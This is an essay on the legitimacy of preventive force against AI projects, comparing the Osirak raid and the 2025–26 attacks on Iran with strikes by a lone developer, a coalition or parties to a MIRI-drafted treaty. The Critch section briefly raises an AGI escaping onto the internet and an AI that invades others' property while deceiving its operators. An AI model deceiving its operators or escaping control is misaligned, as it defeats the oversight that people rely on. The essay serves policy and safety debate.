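When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, it claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq was going to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All 15 members voted for the resolution, including the United States, which had made sure that the text contained no sanctions. The United States also held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered, but released them before the end of the summer.

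The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had never done, and had accepted inspections that satisfied the IAEA. It also said that all states, "especially the developing countries", had a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Governments with small AI industries would probably make the same argument about AI after a strike. The Council pointed out that Israel had acknowledged responsibility and found that Iraq deserved redress, but Israel never paid.

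Opinion of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor improved after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid. But there is evidence that the raid itself drove Iraq to start the secret programme.

The reaction was much more divided when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* reports that Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that Israel's attack was a "preventative strike", a kind most lawyers reject. Just Security reports that in its 17 June letter to the Council, Israel instead cited an "existential and imminent threat", but did not mention Article 51.

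The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, criticized these governments for not explaining the legal basis for their support and raised the concern that preventive force was becoming normal. President Emmanuel Macron, drawing a distinction much like the Kosovo commission's, said that France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon but that the American strikes had no legal basis.

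Most of the lawyers who commented agreed with him about the law. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that Israel acted illegally because Iran had not attacked it, and that the United States could rely only on Israel's claim of self-defence, which failed. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, also rejects the claim. But the same institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the strikes as a lawful response to an imminent attack. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran* argues that the answer depends on intelligence, because the claim of self-defence fails if Iran did not have enough weapons-grade uranium ready or did not intend to use it.

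On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a much longer war. The State Department's legal adviser said the United States was defending itself and Israel, and that the attack continued an existing conflict. Finucane argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the American letter to the Security Council did not identify a legal basis. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that future risks alone do not justify self-defence, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

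Most governments did not clearly take a side on the attack, but more opposed it than supported it. Canada, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Argentina supported it, while France, Italy, Brazil and Turkey opposed it. On 11 March the Security Council condemned Iran for firing missiles and drones at Jordan and the Gulf states in response to the attack.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
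|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Israel | Israel, then the United States | The United States and Israel |
| Main justification | Self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb | An "existential and imminent threat" | Self-defence in a continuing conflict |
| The IAEA's position beforehand | Satisfied with its inspections | Iran in breach of its obligations | Unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile |
| Security Council | Condemned Israel, 15 to 0 | No resolution on the attack | Condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, 13 to 0 |
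| Americans in CNN polls | – | 44% approved, 56% disapproved | 41% approved, 59% disapproved |

The war was less popular abroad. In a survey of 30 countries, an average of 81% opposed it, and Israel was the only country where most people supported it.

### What changed the reception

Three cases are too few to show why some attacks meet less condemnation than others, especially since Israel took part in all three, but they do make some explanations seem more plausible.

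A preventive strike seems more likely to be accepted as legitimate when evidence from a neutral body supports it. In 1981 the inspectors' favorable report on Iraq made Israel's claim hard to believe. On 12 June 2025, a day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency, and Western governments could cite that finding. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. If a developer said that a rival was close to building something lethal, other governments would have to take its word or rely on their own spies.

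Warnings matter less than whether the attacker was willing to accept a peaceful solution. The American ambassador to the UN criticised Israel in 1981 for not exhausting diplomacy first. Iran had received many threats before both later attacks, but it was in talks with the United States. Critics of the 2026 attack said bombing a country during negotiations showed bad faith. NATO had a stronger case in 1999 because the talks over Kosovo had collapsed.

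The number of deaths does not explain how governments voted. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, which killed about 11 people, but adopted no resolution on the fighting in June 2025, which killed more than 1,000 people in Iran.

Power explains the votes better. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution against itself or an ally. In 1981 it let Israel be condemned but protected it from sanctions. However, power did not secure public support for the war with Iran in 2026, even in the United States, where average support fell from 40% in early March to 34% in mid-July. Cost was one reason. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, and in Politico's polling the share of Republicans who wanted to continue the war even if it raised prices fell from 46% in May to 32% in July. A strike on AI compute would impose costs on far more people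 from the first day.

People may also share an attacker's aim and still oppose the attack. In a CBS poll in March, 73% of Americans said it was important to end Iran's nuclear programme permanently, yet most Americans opposed the war. Polls showing widespread fear of AI are therefore poor evidence that the public would support destroying it.

### A developer acting alone

The UN Charter gives companies no right of self-defence, so a developer could not even make the arguments Israel made. Its strike would be a crime, and it could only hope people would think it justified.

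Juries have occasionally taken that view of sabotage. In January 1996 three women broke into a British Aerospace factory in Lancashire and damaged a Hawk jet due to go to Indonesia with hammers. They left a video explaining why, and waited for the police. At their trial they said they had used reasonable force to prevent a crime, because Indonesia could use the jet against civilians in East Timor, which it had occupied since 1975. The damage came to about £1.5 million, but a jury in Liverpool acquitted them and a fourth woman who had helped plan it.

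The women had damaged one aircraft, and human rights groups had documented the killings in East Timor for years. A developer would have taken away services that hundreds of millions of people use because of a danger that nobody had yet seen, and most of its evidence would come from its own research. It would have no allies. If it kept its own AI, it would also face the objection Israel faced in 1981, when the UN Security Council noted that Israel had bombed a reactor while refusing inspections of its own nuclear facilities.

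Opinion of the strike might not improve with time. People came to admire the Osirak raid because inspectors later found an Iraqi weapons programme. If a strike on AI compute prevented a catastrophe, nobody could show that the catastrophe would have happened. The developer's best hope of vindication might be that someone rebuilt a dangerous system and lost control of it, with limited damage.

### Critch's objection to developers planning a strike

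Andrew Critch objects to such a strike mainly because a developer's planning for it does harm years before it happens. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he accepts much of the case for a pivotal act. He agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, could cause human extinction, and that one safe project does not remove the danger if others continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group to build a safe AGI should destroy the others' hardware.

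The difference is in who lets the other projects continue. Critch would say the world does, not the first group. If the world has to stop dangerous projects, the developer need not do it alone. Long before it has AGI, the developer will probably have built other things that influential outsiders had not believed possible. It can show these to them, and they can then help bring in regulation.

He objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build and use ways of disabling hardware, but not to the capability itself. He thinks humanity should develop it for emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. These methods would do less damage than explosives.

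Critch objects partly because the act itself is dangerous. An AI that invades other people's property might be deceiving its operators, or be unsafe in ways they do not understand. But he also thinks the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. Employees change jobs and talk, so rivals will learn that a company is willing to destroy their equipment. They will fear for their physical safety as well as their machines, and will race to build AGI first. Inside the company, managers will have to recruit people willing to act against the rest of the world, and may wonder whether those people would one day act against them. If the team does build something powerful, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop it.

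Readers of the essay replied that Critch was relying on institutions that would not act. One asked what use it was to tell someone who had no way of making the UN care that this was the UN's job, and added, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Others pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though its risks are easier to understand than those of AI and much less money depends on it. About a year later, one of these critics conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work than he had expected.

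Some critics accepted that planning a strike would cause fear, but thought other considerations outweighed this. They said AI companies already have plenty of reasons to race, so one more would make little difference. One critic thought a developer was many times more likely to succeed by acting alone than by persuading all the major governments. This seems too optimistic about acting alone. Disabling the chips may be easier than negotiating a treaty, but if success means that nobody rebuilds, the developer also needs cooperation from governments whose property it has just destroyed.

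In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an alternative in which several states and companies each build part of a network that would shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any sufficient plan would be. Sharing the work among many institutions would probably make the plan more acceptable to those who took part, but it would be no less coercive for those who refused.

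### A coalition of states

Unlike a developer, a state could lawfully carry out a strike if it persuaded the Security Council to authorise force. The Council can do so once it has found a threat to peace, a phrase it interprets broadly. In 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could make the same finding about superintelligence if none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed it.

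A coalition led by the United States and China would have less need to use force. The two countries have about four fifths of the world's AI compute and could switch off most of it under their own laws. They might use force against the rest, in places such as Malaysia, the Gulf and Europe. Other governments would be more likely to believe the danger was real if the two countries had already given up their own machines, since neither would do that lightly.

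If the United States and its allies destroyed Chinese data centres without the UN Security Council's approval, they would be relying on a claim of preventive self-defence, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. They might avoid formal condemnation because the United States has a veto, but many governments would suspect them of protecting an American lead in AI, particularly if American data centres were still running.

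### Parties enforcing a treaty

In an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called on governments to agree on a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. He wrote that they should track all GPUs sold, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and fear a war between nations less than a violation of the limit. He later stressed that he meant force by states under an international agreement, not violence by individuals. Many people found the proposal absurd at the time. When a reporter quoted the essay at a White House briefing, others in the room laughed.

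The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since drafted the idea as a treaty. The two main versions are *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a longer one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the longer version, countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

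Article XII covers what the drafts call "Protective Actions". They range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware, and would work as follows:

1. A member needs "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside the agreement or outside it.
2. Except in an emergency, other measures come first, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
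3. The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and must keep harm to civilians as low as practical. It cannot be a pretext for changing a government or taking territory.
4. The attacker publishes a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, naming its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
5. Other members agree not to retaliate.
6. An executive council reviews the action afterwards, and can reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions if the attack was unjustified.

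These rules address many of the weaknesses of earlier preventive attacks. A country under suspicion has five days to explain itself, and the council can send inspectors, whom the country must admit within 24 hours. By the time anyone used force, there might be evidence from sources other than the attacker. The published statement also tells the target how to end the attack, and that kind of assurance makes a threat more effective. Members would not have to prove that a project is dangerous, because the annotated draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

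That presumption may be the hardest part to defend in public. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Millions of people have used R1 or models like it without harm. The limit is low because better algorithms let the same amount of computing produce a more capable model each year. But a government that bombed a data centre for training another R1 would struggle to convince anyone that it had acted in self-defence. The drafts call such an attack "pre-emptive", although in the usual legal terms it would be preventive.

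Countries that never joined would have a stronger objection, since the members' consent does not bind them and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any other agreement. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI hardware, and it could still be attacked afterward. Scher and colleagues compare this to North Korea, which faced UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not include force.

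Other precedents include Stuxnet, the June 2025 attacks on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. They show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that other states accept their right to do so.

Cyprus is a closer precedent for a treaty that permits force, and a discouraging one. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take action in Cyprus, but only to restore the constitutional order they had guaranteed. In July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, Turkey cited this right and invaded. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. The MIRI drafts forbid permanent occupation, but that ban would be hard to enforce against a great power.

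The choice of reviewers also affects how fair the system would seem. The annotated draft has a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten that rotate. It decides by majority, so it could rule against the United States or China. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council would at first consist of only those two countries, and both would presumably have to agree before it could rule against either. That might make them more likely to sign, but it would give everyone else less reason to trust the reviews.

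Neither draft is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as only one example of what governments might sign. Still, parties to such a treaty would have a much better claim to legitimacy than a developer or a small coalition, at least when acting against a member that had accepted the rules.

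### The oversight proposals of 2026

Governments took more interest in international AI oversight in late 2026, but nothing they proposed would authorise force. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. The agreement therefore contains no limits that anyone could enforce.

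On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. G20 declarations are political promises rather than treaties, and the Security Council would still have to authorise any use of force that was not self-defence.

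A claimant might still cite the compact. If every large economy had agreed that humans must keep control of AI, a state that attacked a runaway project could say it was upholding a principle its target had accepted. Lawyers would reject this as a justification for force, but it might persuade some of the public. The independent checks could matter more. If outside inspectors had reported that a project was dangerous before the attack, other governments would have less reason to think the attacker had invented the danger. If the inspectors had found nothing wrong, the attacker would be in much the same position as Israel after Osirak.
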